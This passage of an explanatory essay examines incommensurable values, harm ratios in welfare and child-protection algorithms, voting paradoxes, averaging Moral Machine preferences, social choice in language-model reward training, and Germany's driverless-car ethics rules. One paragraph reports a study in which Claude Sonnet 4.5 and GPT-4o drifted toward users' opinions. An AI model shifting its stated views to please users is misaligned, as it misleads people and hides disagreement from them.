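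The diagnosis affects what an official should do. If she lacks knowledge, she should commission more research. If the options are on a par, Chang thinks she may choose either. If they are incomparable, Chang thinks no choice between them can be justified by reason. The economist Amartya Sen requires only that she not pick an option worse than another available one, so on his view she may still act when options are incomparable.

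### When whole moral systems differ

The woman choosing a career applies one set of standards to both options. Some philosophers think that people from different moral traditions share no such set. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend made a similar claim about scientific theories, which Chang illustrates with a rock rolling down a hill. Aristotle's physics explains the rock's motion by the purpose of its matter, while Newton's explains it by gravity. On this view, neither theory can therefore be properly understood or judged in the other's terms.

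In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre applies a similar idea to modern moral debates, such as the one over medical care. One side argues that justice requires equal access, so the state should provide care and abolish private practice. The other argues that people have a right to make their own agreements, so doctors and patients should be free to choose each other. Each conclusion follows from its premises, but one argument starts from equality and the other from liberty, and MacIntyre thinks modern societies have lost any shared standard for weighing the two. He traces the premises to older traditions in which their terms had a settled role.

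The same reasoning applies to the Brahmin family that objects to a mourning son's haircut. If "death pollution" has no equivalent in English, a translator might call it "disrespect" or "bad hygiene". An official who relied on either translation would misunderstand the objection and weigh a different concern instead.

Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) contains the classic reply. Davidson was writing about systems of concepts in general, but his argument can be adapted to moral ones:

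1. An observer has grounds to say that strangers have a moral system only if she can interpret much of what they say and do.
2. To interpret them, she has to assume that they share many of her beliefs, such as that injuries hurt and that parents usually care about their children.
3. So she could never have grounds to say that a moral system was completely untranslatable.

Davidson's reply works well against total untranslatability. Anyone who reports that Brahmins have a rule about death pollution already understands that it is a rule, that it is connected with mourning and that breaking it is serious. But the reply is less effective against MacIntyre's claim about standards, because people can understand each other perfectly and still have no agreed way to settle their dispute. An English doctor can learn what death pollution is from a page of explanation without learning how much it should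 count in a hospital's rules on handling bodies.

In *The Truth in Relativism*, Bernard Williams distinguishes real from notional confrontations. A confrontation is real if people on one side could adopt the other's way of life, and notional if they couldn't. Nobody today can live as a Bronze Age chief did, so Williams thinks there is little point in asking whether the chief's outlook was right. A city can't set that question aside when its own residents disagree. A Brahmin family and a secular doctor who live on the same street need one hospital rule, and either might come to see the matter as the other does.

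### The exchange rate inside an algorithm

A philosopher can leave two options unranked, but a program that sorts thousands of cases has to do something with each one. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil argued in *How do you quantify morality?* (2016) that the designers of such programs therefore have to decide how much worse one harm is than another. One of her examples is AURA, a program for finding child abuse victims in Los Angeles. Officials who rely on it might take a child from parents who would never have hurt her, or leave a child with parents who do. O'Neil says nobody can claim to have built a moral decision into the program without first setting the ratio between these harms.

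The ratio determines the threshold. Let wrongly removing a child count as one unit of harm and wrongly leaving her count as *r* units. If the probability of abuse is *p*, then leaving her has an expected harm of *p* × *r*, and removing her has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Removal does less expected harm when

*p* > 1/(1 + *r*)

Officials should act when the probability of abuse is above 20% if *r* is 4, or above 50% if *r* is 1.

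Anyone can also work backwards from a threshold *t* to the ratio it implies, (1 − *t*)/*t*. Amsterdam planned to investigate welfare applicants who scored above 0.56. If the scores were accurate probabilities, the city was treating a missed case as about 0.79 times (0.44/0.56) as bad as a wrongful investigation. The scores may not have been accurate probabilities, and the city may have chosen the threshold for some other reason, such as how many cases its investigators could handle. Even then, it would have acted on an exchange rate that nobody had chosen.

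O'Neil adds that people who argue about these programs often talk as if only one of the harms mattered, which makes the ratio zero or infinite. If *r* were infinite, officials would remove a child on the slightest suspicion, and if it were zero, they would remove a child only if they were certain. Philosophers call an infinite ratio "trumping", because any amount of one value then outweighs any amount of the other. This is still a comparison of the two values, though an extreme one.

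Some people think that setting any rate is a moral mistake. Raz describes a man who is insulted when he is offered money to leave his spouse for a month. Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes the man capable of companionship. Chang replies that if the two were incomparable, neither could rank above the other, yet people who refuse such offers plainly rank friendship above money, at least up to some very large sum. She also doubts that people give life absolute priority over smaller goods. An emergency doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day may work 16 and spend some of the remaining time on good meals, without misjudging what life is worth. A hospital that allows this already accepts some trade-off between saving lives and its staff's ordinary pleasures.

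An implied rate doesn't prove that two harms have a common unit. If the woman chooses music over law, an economist can work out a salary at which she would have switched, but that number describes her decision and didn't help her make it. Similarly, a threshold records what a city has decided, or has come to accept without deciding.

It can also be hard to infer a rate from a program's mistakes. Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud accused more than 20,000 innocent people, and the state collected fines from many of them. O'Neil concludes that the program gave far too little weight to the harm of accusing an innocent person, but adds that it was "probably just a bad program". Both could be true. A higher threshold for accusing someone would correct the weight, but it would do little for a program that can't distinguish fraud from a typing error.

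### Three policies and two scores

Suppose a city is considering three welfare policies. It scores each one out of 10 for how much help reaches poor residents, and again for how well it protects their privacy. Policy A scores (8, 3), B scores (5, 6) and C scores (4, 5). If *w* is the weight on help, between 0 and 1, then

total = *w* × help + (1 − *w*) × privacy

This comes to 3 + 5*w* for A, 6 − *w* for B and 5 − *w* for C.

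| Policy | Total if *w* = 0.3 | Total if *w* = 0.5 | Total if *w* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| B | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| C | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

B beats C on both values, so it beats C at every weight. A beats B only if 3 + 5*w* is greater than 6 − *w*, that is, if *w* exceeds one half. A beats C if *w* exceeds one third. Without choosing a weight, the city can rank B above C but can't rank A against either. This partial ranking is already useful, because the city can discard C as long as B is available.

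Residents who can't agree on a weight may agree on a range. If everyone accepts that *w* lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the city can rank one policy above another if the first scores higher at every weight in that range. The only ranking this gives is still B over C. If they narrow the range to between 0.4 and 0.7, A also beats C. If they agree only that a point of help matters more than a point of privacy, *w* is above one half and A beats both B and C.

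The range from 0.3 to 0.7 also reproduces the small-improvement argument. If A is improved slightly to (8.2, 3.2), the new version beats the old one at every weight but beats B only when *w* exceeds about 0.47. It is therefore better than A but still not ranked above B, just as the raise made law better without making it better than music. There could be different reasons for using a range of weights. The city may not know the right weight, "matters more" may be vague, or several weights may be reasonable. Rabinowicz develops the last idea. On his account, one option is better than another if rationality requires everyone to prefer it, and two are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one.

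The policies should be compared one weight at a time. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that giving each option an interval of values can't capture parity. Intervals lose information even in this example, where A's total runs from 4.5 to 6.5 and the improved version's from 4.7 to 6.7. Because the intervals overlap, they don't show that the improved version has the higher total at every weight.

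Partial rankings can also let a city move to a worse policy through a series of permissible changes. Suppose the range is 0.3 to 0.7 and the city has adopted B. A new council can permissibly switch to A because neither policy ranks above the other, and a later council can switch from A to C for the same reason. But C is worse than B for both help and privacy. Broome thinks a person who changes course this way isn't irrational if she disowns her earlier choice, but is in a puzzling position if she endorses both choices at once. Chang thinks someone who chooses between options on a par can commit herself to one, which gives her a new reason to stick with it. A simpler safeguard for a city is to compare every proposal with the policies it has abandoned as well as the current one.

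The philosopher Caspar Hare introduced another puzzle, which involves uncertainty. Suppose a court is equally likely to rule for the claimants or for the city. One plan leads to an improved A if the claimants win and an improved B if the city wins. The other leads to the original B if the claimants win and the original A if the city wins. Whichever way the court rules, the city won't be able to say that the first plan turned out better, because neither of the two policies it would be comparing ranks above the other. Yet the first plan guarantees an improved policy. Hare argues for choosing it, and comparing the plans by weights leads to the same choice, because the average of the two improved policies ranks above the average of the originals at every weight.

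B ranks above C as long as 5 is more help than 4 and 6 is more privacy than 5. But the threshold of one half depends on the gap in help between 8 and 5 being three times the gap between 5 and 4. If the city knew only the order, it could just as well score help as 6, 5 and 4, and help would then need a weight above three quarters for A to beat B. The threshold also depends on the units. If the city scored help out of 20 instead, a weight above one third would be enough. So a resident who says that help deserves "60% of the weight" hasn't said anything definite unless she knows how the city calculates the points.

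Adding up the scores also assumes that a point of privacy is worth the same number of points of help no matter how little privacy is left. Someone who thinks no policy should score below 4 on privacy would reject A whatever the weights, and the formula can't reflect her view unless the city adds a minimum privacy score.

### Fixed weights and fixed categories

Similar problems arise in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 alignment papers and found that most of them don't define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. If a developer asks people which of two answers they prefer and trains a model on the results, the model learns some relative weight for, say, honesty and kindness, though nobody may have asked what that weight should be.

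Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that pluralism is a basic obstacle to any fixed specification of values. A utility function gives every outcome a number and so ranks every pair of outcomes. If human values leave some pairs unranked, no utility function can represent those values completely. Designers can instead keep every option that no other option beats on all values, such as A and B in the example. Spizzirri replies that this only postpones the problem, because the system eventually has to act. It must then use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time. In Spizzirri's view, a system that chooses arbitrarily can no longer claim to be aligned with human values.

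The point about utility functions is sound, but the point about arbitrary choice is too strong. If A and B are on a par, a city that tosses a coin between them still respects its values, because it has rejected C and every other worse option. Spizzirri also takes from Berlin the view that there are no correct weights. Some weights can be wrong even if no single weight is correct, as Michigan's apparently was if its program gave almost no weight to the harm of false accusations.

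Spizzirri objects mainly to closure, the point at which a specification stops changing in response to what it governs, and pluralism is only one of three problems behind that objection. Spizzirri accepts that a closed specification is often adequate for limited tools that people monitor from outside. A points formula for kidneys that a committee reviews every year seems to be such a tool. Spizzirri also concedes that a system whose values keep developing would still have to resolve conflicts whenever it acted. Constant revision could also give two patients with identical records different answers in March and June. Pluralism is therefore a good reason to review the weights regularly, but not to abandon them.

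Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, asks who chose the categories in the first place. In one project, residents and community groups proposed 634 concepts for judging public spaces, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety, comfort and inclusivity. Participants then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, and the developers used majority votes to turn these into training data for an image generator. When people later compared the retrained generator with the original, they favoured the retrained one more often, but many comparisons came out neutral. A neutral answer might mean that the images were equally good, that their strengths and weaknesses balanced out or that a picture couldn't show what mattered, and training on simple preferences discards those differences.

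Mushkani uses "ontological flattening" for the general problem, in which designers turn a contested idea into a fixed category, lose track of the disagreement about it and give the people affected no effective way to challenge it. In another of the projects, a model that rated how inclusive streets were could shift towards rating how attractive they looked in photographs, although participants had also linked inclusivity to acceptance and belonging. Mushkani wants affected people to have authority over categories and measures as well as a chance to object to results.

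The evidence for this remedy is limited. The three cases come from Mushkani's own related projects and illustrate the problem without testing the solution, and Mushkani says that no one has yet shown that the proposed audit framework improves decisions. The cases also can't establish that affected people ought to have such authority, because that is a claim about legitimacy. Even with shared authority, values would still have to be weighed. Mushkani accepts that cities still have to act and suggests that they make provisional decisions, give public reasons, record dissent and provide a way to reopen the decisions.

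But the diagnosis applies even to the simplest part of the welfare example. Suppose claimants say that the city forgot to ask whether each policy treats them with dignity, and the city adds a dignity score of 2 for A, 4 for B and 7 for C. B no longer beats C on every value, so the only ranking that had held at every weight depended on which two values the city had chosen to score.

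## Can many people's judgements be combined into one standard?

Even after a city settles which values to score, its residents will weigh them differently. It therefore needs an aggregation rule, which turns many people's judgements into one collective verdict. Different rules can produce opposite verdicts from the same judgements, and choosing between them is partly a moral decision.

### Majorities that go round in circles

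Suppose three equally large groups rank three principles for driverless cars: X (save more lives), Y (save the young) and Z (never swerve). One group ranks them XYZ, another YZX and another ZXY. Two of the three groups prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Each group has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a loop, which researchers call a Condorcet cycle.

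A legislature could still hold votes, but the order of voting would decide the result, so whoever sets the agenda could choose the principle. If the legislature votes between X and Y and then puts the winner against Z, Z wins. If it starts with Y and Z, X wins, and if it starts with Z and X, Y wins.

The economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem in 1950 which implies that no clever change to the voting procedure will fully solve this problem. In its usual modern form, it covers any rule that turns the rankings of a finite group of people into a collective ranking of three or more options. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all five of these conditions:

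1. It works for every combination of individual rankings.
2. It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
3. If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the collective ranking.
4. The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
5. There is no dictator, a person whose preferences always prevail.

Every method in use gives up at least one condition or requires more from people than a ranking. Majority voting between pairs of options gives up the guarantee against cycles. The Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it, gives up condition 4. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) includes an example in which half the voters rank five options JKLMN and the other half rank them MNJKL. J beats M by 6 points to 5. But if K and L drop out, M beats J by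 3 points to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about J or M.

Another way out is to give up condition 1 and use a rule only where people's rankings follow a pattern. Suppose residents choose how many points a kidney patient should get for each year of waiting, and each resident prefers numbers closer to their own ideal. Majority voting can't produce a cycle here, and the median ideal wins. If five residents want 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 points, the median is 3 and the average is 4.2. The median is also harder to manipulate. If the resident who wants 10 points claims to want 100, the average rises to 22.2 but the median stays at 3.

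Another way to avoid Arrow's theorem is to add up numerical scores, which can record how strongly people prefer an option as well as the order. But this requires one person's point to be worth as much as another's, which brings back the problem of finding a common scale. Collective judgement is therefore still possible, but people who want a collective standard have to decide which desirable property to give up.

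### Counting people or countries

Anyone combining judgements has to decide whether to give each person or each country equal weight. Suppose 40% of a country of 90 million people approve a rule for driverless cars, and so do 90% of a country of 10 million. If each person counts equally, support is 45%, because 36 million plus 9 million people approve out of 100 million. If each country counts equally, support is the average of 40% and 90%, which is 65%. If approval requires a majority, the rule passes only when countries are weighted equally.

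Counting each person equally treats individuals as equals, but the large country can outvote the small one on everything. Counting each country equally prevents this by giving each citizen of the small country nine times the weight of a citizen of the large one. A compromise is to weight countries by the square root of their population. The large country then counts three times as much as the small one. With 40% support in the large country and 90% in the small one, overall support is (3 × 40% + 90%)/4, or 52.5%. More data can't show which method is correct, because the choice depends on whether individuals or peoples are owed equal treatment.

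An online survey that simply pools its participants weights each country by how many of its people visited the site, which is hard to defend as a principle.

### Averaging 1.3 million moral models

Noothigattu and colleagues pooled participants in this way when they built a system to make decisions from Moral Machine data. They had 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. Their method is to collect the choices, learn a model of each person's preferences, combine the models into one, and apply the combined model to new dilemmas.

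They described each outcome by 23 features, mostly counts of the Moral Machine's characters. As in the formula of Agrawal and colleagues, each feature has a weight, but here every person *i* has their own list of weights, *βᵢ*, so an outcome *x* has a typical value to them of *βᵢ* · *x*. The probability that the person prefers *x* to another outcome *z* is

P(*x* preferred to *z*) = Φ(*βᵢ* · (*x* − *z*))

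where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a difference of 0 into 50% and a difference of 1 into 84%. The researchers chose the weights that made each person's actual answers most probable. Then they took the plain average of everyone's weights, and the system chooses the outcome to which these average weights give the highest value.

Suppose Eva gives each child saved a weight of 0.8 and each adult 0.5. She slightly prefers saving two adults (1.0) to saving one child (0.8), and would choose the adults about 58% of the time. Tom's weights are 1.4 and 0.4, so he prefers saving the child, by 1.4 to 0.8. The average weights are 1.1 and 0.45, which also favour the child, by 1.1 to 0.9. The average matches Tom's preference because the gap between his totals for the two options (0.6) is wider than the gap between Eva's (0.2).

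The gap may not mean that Tom cares more, because this model gives larger weights to people whose answers follow a clear pattern than to people who waver. The averaging step does not correct for this, so someone who applies a crude rule without thinking could have more influence than someone who finds the dilemmas hard.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that once there is one combined model of this kind, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. The option with the highest average value wins or ties under any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. The Borda count and most other familiar rules meet these conditions. The model also never generates a pattern of rankings like the one in the example with J and M.

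The proof is sound, but it doesn't settle how to combine the judgements of people who disagree, because averaging has already combined them. In the cycle between X, Y and Z, suppose each group gives its favourite 2 points, its second choice 1 and its last choice 0. All three principles average 1 point, so the cycle becomes a tie. If one group felt a little more strongly and gave its favourite more than 2 points, that principle would win. Averaging settles the cycle by the strength of people's preferences, which is a moral choice that the theorem can't justify.

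The researchers compared the combined model's choices on 3,000 new dilemmas with the results of a Borda count among the individual models, which they estimated by sampling. The two agreed in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. Averaging therefore gives nearly the same choices as the full vote, but the test doesn't measure whether the individual models are accurate. In a simulation with ten features, models learned from 30 answers per person picked the right winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 answers per person raised this to 92.4%. Most Moral Machine users gave far fewer answers. Noothigattu and colleagues accept this limitation, but point to later work that improved accuracy by using information from the other models to learn each one.

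They hope that careless answers will cancel out across so many people. This is reasonable for mistakes in different directions, but averaging won't remove a prejudice that most participants share. The Outline's *What would the average human do?* reports that a journalist asked one of the researchers, Ariel Procaccia, whether the system would kill a homeless person or someone with a home. It would kill the homeless person. Procaccia called the system a proof of concept and said it wasn't ready for use. The researchers intended it only for dilemmas that couldn't be resolved by any technical or legal means, and they suggested adding ethical principles that would take priority over the vote. A principle against using social status would have protected the homeless person, but somebody would have to justify it without relying on the average.

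### What averaging does to minorities

If 30% of people hold a different view from the rest, averaging gives them their way in less than 30% of disputes, as Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) show in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* They assume that there are two groups and that everyone within a group agrees, and they treat each group's weights as an arrow of length 1. The angle *φ* between the arrows measures how much the groups disagree. At 90° they disagree on half of all dilemmas, and at 180° on all of them.

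The average arrow lies between the two, closer to the majority's. If the minority's share is *α*, the angle *c* between the average and the majority satisfies

tan *c* = *α* sin *φ* / (1 − *α* + *α* cos *φ*)

and the minority wins a fraction *c*/*φ* of the disputes. For a minority of 30%, this works out at 26% of disputes when the groups disagree about half of all dilemmas. When they disagree about five sixths of them (150°), it falls to 12.5%. The minority's share of victories shrinks as the disagreement grows, because the two arrows increasingly cancel each other out and what remains points the majority's way.

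Things get worse if people misreport their views. The majority can exaggerate its position away from the minority's, so that the average lands exactly on the majority's true position. Feffer and colleagues studied equilibria in which each group settles on a single report and neither could do better by changing its own. Whenever such an equilibrium exists, the majority wins every dispute, but none exists if the groups are nearly opposed and close in size.

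This strategic result probably says little about the Moral Machine, whose visitors were playing with an online quiz and had no obvious reason to misreport their preferences. It is more worrying for a public consultation in which organised groups know that their answers will set policy. The result for honest voters holds without any misreporting, but it depends on real disagreement. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) grouped Moral Machine participants by country and found that randomly drawn dilemmas usually produced very similar preferences. The researchers therefore had to construct dilemmas with high disagreement to compare the rules, and on those a single combined model performed much like a rule that picks the most popular option. Averaging may be harmless in most cases but still fail minorities in the cases where they need protection.

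The alternatives also have drawbacks. Feffer and colleagues show that taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in their two-group setting, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. A random dictatorship, which picks one person by lot and follows their judgement, gives a 30% minority a 30% chance of winning each dispute, and nobody gains by lying. But the person picked might hold an appalling view. Drawing lots also suits a long series of small decisions better than one large one. Over 100 disputes the minority would win about 30, but if one draw set a permanent hospital rule, it would have a 70% chance of getting nothing.

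### Four rules and four winners

Suppose three equally large neighbourhoods are choosing between four plans for a health clinic. The table shows how many days each plan would cut from the wait for an appointment.

| Plan | North | Centre | South | Majority contests won | Average | Worst-off | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5.7 | 1 | 60 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 18 | 0 | 7.3 | 2 | 72 |
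| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4.0 | 4 | 64 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5.7 | 3 | 135 |

Plan 1 wins a majority vote, because North and Centre both prefer it to every other plan. Plan 2 has the highest average benefit, because South gains so much from it. Plan 3 does most for whichever neighbourhood gains least. Plan 4 wins under the mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, which multiplies together what each party gains compared with having no agreement and picks the plan with the highest product. A plan that gives one party almost nothing therefore scores badly.

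Each rule can be defended, but each has a drawback. Majority voting gives South only one day. Averaging picks the plan that two of the three neighbourhoods like least. Compared with Plan 4, protecting the worst-off takes five days from North and one from Centre to give South one more. The product rule avoids these extremes here, but it counts only gains over having no agreement, so a group that would lose little if talks broke down can demand more.

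The product has a further advantage when people's gains share no common unit. If South's days mattered half as much as everyone else's, halving its figures would make Plan 1 the winner on average. But the change would also halve every product, so Plan 4 would still win. The city would need to know what each neighbourhood gets without an agreement, but not how much a day is worth to one neighbourhood compared with another.

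### Which compromise do people prefer?

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people side with the utilitarian sum or with the Nash product. They use the product to represent contractualism, the idea that a fair arrangement is one that everybody affected could agree to. If *uₐ* is what group *a* gets and *bₐ* is its size, the two rules choose the proposal with the highest value of

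sum = Σ *bₐuₐ*

product = Π *uₐ*^(*bₐ*)

Participants chose the "best compromise" from three proposals for three equal groups. In one example, the proposals cut the cost of a medical visit for the three groups by $(51, 1, 1), $(1, 101, 101) and $(51, 51, 51). The second proposal has the largest sum, 203 compared with 153 for the third, but the third has by far the largest product. Other versions concerned waiting times, travel times and years of life.

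When the two rules disagreed and participants saw only numbers, 53.7% of answers matched the product and 17.1% matched the sum. Guessing would have given each a third. When participants also saw charts, between 67% and 76% matched the product. One chart showed each proposal as an area, which should have made the sum easier to see, but people who saw it still preferred the product, so the charts probably didn't create the preference. People also preferred the proposal with the highest product to the one that did most for the worst-off group.

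The results without charts are less reliable, because even when both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42.4% of answers matched it. All the participants were American adults. The researchers also asked for a compromise, a word that already suggests giving something to everyone, so someone might call (51, 51, 51) the best compromise and still think a health department ought to choose the larger total saving.

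Moore and colleagues estimate that the two rules would disagree in 0.7% of Moral Machine cases and 15% of cases from another collection of moral dilemmas, though they describe these figures as rough. The experiment is decent evidence that adding up benefits isn't the neutral default that many researchers assume. It can't establish that the product is the right rule, because the survey responses are themselves judgements that someone has to aggregate.

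### Voting rules inside language models

Developers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale. They commonly use people's choices between pairs of answers to train a "reward model", which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews what this does when people disagree. If developers had unlimited comparisons and could give every answer its own score, the standard method would rank the answers to a question exactly as the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule, does. Developers would then be applying that rule, probably without having chosen it.

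They would also share its sensitivity to the list of options. A language model can word the same answer in dozens of ways, and adding near-copies of one answer can change the scores of the others. Giving less weight to answers that have many similar answers in the list can correct this, but someone must first define when two answers count as similar.

Another problem arises because real reward models can't score every answer separately. In a simplified setting where the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the trained model can rank another answer above the one everyone prefers. This violates even the unanimity condition in Arrow's list. The proof shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

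Halpern and colleagues also explain why simple comparisons can't support every moral aim. If 50% of people prefer each of two answers, they may all be nearly indifferent, or they may be split into two camps with strong feelings. A developer who wants to avoid badly upsetting anyone needs to know which is the case. One comparison per person isn't enough to tell, but two can be, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. A city that asks residents a single yes-or-no question about a policy has the same problem.

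When majorities form a cycle, one proposed solution is a maximal lottery, which picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other option or mixture of options can beat the lottery on average in a majority comparison. For the three groups ranking X, Y and Z, it gives each principle a probability of one third. This is fair to the groups, but if officials drew lots for each case, they could treat two identical welfare applicants differently. They could avoid that by drawing once and applying the result to everyone.

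In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) compare several rules on data about kidney allocation, food donations, Moral Machine dilemmas and language model answers. They assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features and that the developers know which questions the system will face. They measure how much better or worse off each person would be under each rule, by that person's own preferences, than if the system chose at random.

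Wojtowicz and colleagues used data from 2,387 people who had compared language model answers, and found that maximising average welfare left some of them worse off than random choice would. The standard training method and a random dictatorship did too. The researchers then maximised the average on condition that nobody fell below a set floor, which is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who otherwise would. This protected those people, but average welfare dropped further as the floor rose, mainly because a small number of people had preferences that were hard to satisfy without lowering the average. A city could use the same method to limit how badly its policy treats any group, as long as the group's preferences are in the data and the features capture what its members care about. The researchers leave open who should set the weights and floors, but point out that the standard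 method already sets weights through the choice of people who compare the answers.

Few developers have made this choice openly. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that developers rarely use methods from voting theory when training language models. Even a project that asked the public to help write a model's principles offered no formal guarantees about how it combined people's views.

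Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that better aggregation wouldn't be enough. A chatbot that agrees with every user reproduces the whole range of public opinion, yet shows no user a view other than their own. In a small test on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to move towards the user's opinion and seldom changed position for good reasons. The test covered conversations, so it is only weak evidence about policy rules, but a collective verdict can also hide disagreement. An official who knows only that residents approve a fraud model can't tell whether 51% or 99% of them do, or whether the opponents are mostly the welfare claimants it scores. The city can easily fix that by publishing each group's judgement of the model alongside the combined result.

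## Can judgements collected worldwide guide policy in one place?

Officials in a city that hasn't collected its residents' views may be tempted to use the Moral Machine's worldwide data, although hardly any of the participants live there. Since the results came out in 2018, researchers have argued about whether officials should use them at all.

### The objections

Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) put their verdict in the title of a letter to *Nature*, *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. The philosopher John Harris rejects the whole enterprise in *The Immoral Machine* (2019). He thinks the experimenters are arguing in four steps, all of which fail:

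1. Find out what "public morality" would prefer to happen.
2. Use the answer to claim popular acceptance, and to persuade buyers and manufacturers that the cars contain the best solutions.
3. Treat this agreement as a moral licence.
4. Conclude that a car may spare or condemn people outside it in order to save itself and its occupants.

*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) sets out Harris's reasons and answers them. Harris thinks that public morality develops slowly, through history, art and experience, so nobody can discover it by collecting quick clicks, and that majorities can be wrong. He compares the project to "deciding whether the world is flat by finding out what people would prefer". He also objects that the experimenters ignore the law. In 1884, an English court convicted of murder two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten their cabin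 boy to stay alive. Harris sees no reason why a car should have a permission that the sailors lacked.

An article in The Conversation is more favourable to the experiment but gives surveys only a limited role. It argues that ethical machines should follow people's best judgements, whereas an online quiz collects their first ones. The dilemmas also leave out risk. Suppose a car must take either a 10% chance of killing a child or a 50% chance of killing a pensioner, and the child's death would be *k* times as bad. Risking the child does less expected harm if 0.1*k* is less than 0.5, or *k* is below 5. A user who saves the child when each option means certain death for one of them shows only that she puts *k* above 1, which doesn't settle which risk she would want the car to take.

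The article's other objection is that citizens in a democracy owe each other reasons. A driver who had run someone over could hardly justify it by pointing out that most people would have done the same.

### What the Moral Machine team wants

Harris's third step attributes to the team a claim its members reject. In their Behavioral Scientist article, *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, they write that nobody should translate the preferences directly into policy or hand them to engineers as code. His fourth step doesn't fit the results, since users slightly preferred saving pedestrians over passengers.

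The team argues that even wise and well-meaning experts need some way of learning what the public wants. Telephone polls are expensive and miss people who don't answer. American agencies invite comments on draft regulations, but few people outside the affected industries notice, and the drafts can be too technical for lay readers. An online experiment is cheap, reaches millions and can vary the dilemmas at random. Experts who reject what the public prefers will at least know that they need to explain why.

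The team accepts that its visitors were unrepresentative and its scenarios were simplified. It therefore wants local governments to run their own studies on representative samples, perhaps using the Moral Machine as a starting point.

This is a modest position, but the team doesn't always keep to it. According to Paulo and colleagues, the original 2018 paper assumed that ethicists' recommendations would be "useless" if they departed too far from the public's views. This prediction is plausible, because people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose choices they hate, but it is no reason to think the ethicists would be wrong. The Behavioral Scientist article also suggests that divided experts could use public preferences as a tiebreaker, in which case the data would decide the outcome rather than just inform it.

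Paulo and colleagues reply to Harris that laws can change, so a conflict with current law doesn't prove that a preference is immoral. They also distinguish a sailor who acts in an emergency from a legislature that writes a rule years in advance. The distinction is sound, but it partly supports Harris. German law can excuse a desperate person who saves himself at someone else's expense, because demanding that he sacrifice himself would be asking too much. A programmer is in no such danger when she writes the rule, so she needs a justification rather than an excuse.

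They are also sceptical of moral expertise, citing research that found no evidence that philosophical training makes people's moral judgements less sensitive to the order or framing of questions. This is a good reason not to defer to philosophers' gut reactions, but it doesn't make the public's reactions more reliable.

### The German rules

Germany relied on experts. Its transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of fourteen that included philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates, according to TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. Executives from Daimler and Volkswagen also sat on it. The members held five plenary meetings, questioned outside experts and tried out automated cars. Their description of the procedure mentions no public survey. Paulo and colleagues quote Jean-François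 Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine researchers, who sees nothing wrong with trusting experts but regrets that citizens had no chance to state their preferences, especially where the experts disagreed.

The table compares the commission's rules with the Moral Machine results. The percentages are shares of choices, calculated from the effect sizes that Paulo and colleagues report.

| Choice | Moral Machine users | German commission |
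|---|---|---|
| People or animals | Saved people in 79% of choices | Put people first |
| More lives or fewer | Saved the larger group in 75.5% | Programming that reduces injuries in general may be justifiable, but nobody may offset victims against one another |
| Young or old | Saved the young in 74.5% | Make no distinction by age |
| Fit or unfit | Saved the fit in 58% | Make no distinction by physical constitution |
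| Women or men | Saved women in 56% | Make no distinction by sex |
| Pedestrians or passengers | Saved pedestrians in 55% | People who create the risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it |

The experts and the users agree about animals and clearly disagree about age, but it is harder to say whether they agree about the number of lives. The Behavioral Scientist article describes the commission's position as an apparent attempt to combine two contradictory opinions that nobody could act on together.

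The commission reconciles them by considering when the choice is made. It starts from a 2006 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on the Aviation Security Act, which would have let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked plane. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would treat those sacrificed as mere instruments. But a programmer who writes general software doesn't know who the victims will be. If her program lowers the risk to "every single road user in equal measure", it is in everyone's interest beforehand, including the people it eventually harms. The commission compares this to vaccination, which makes everyone safer even though it will injure a few people nobody can identify in advance.

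This removes the contradiction for some programs, such as one that makes everybody safer by braking earlier. A program that always steers towards the smaller group could still fail the commission's condition. It would reduce everyone's risk if everyone were equally likely to be in either group, but a courier who cycles alone all day will nearly always be the smaller group, so the program could raise his risk while saving lives overall.

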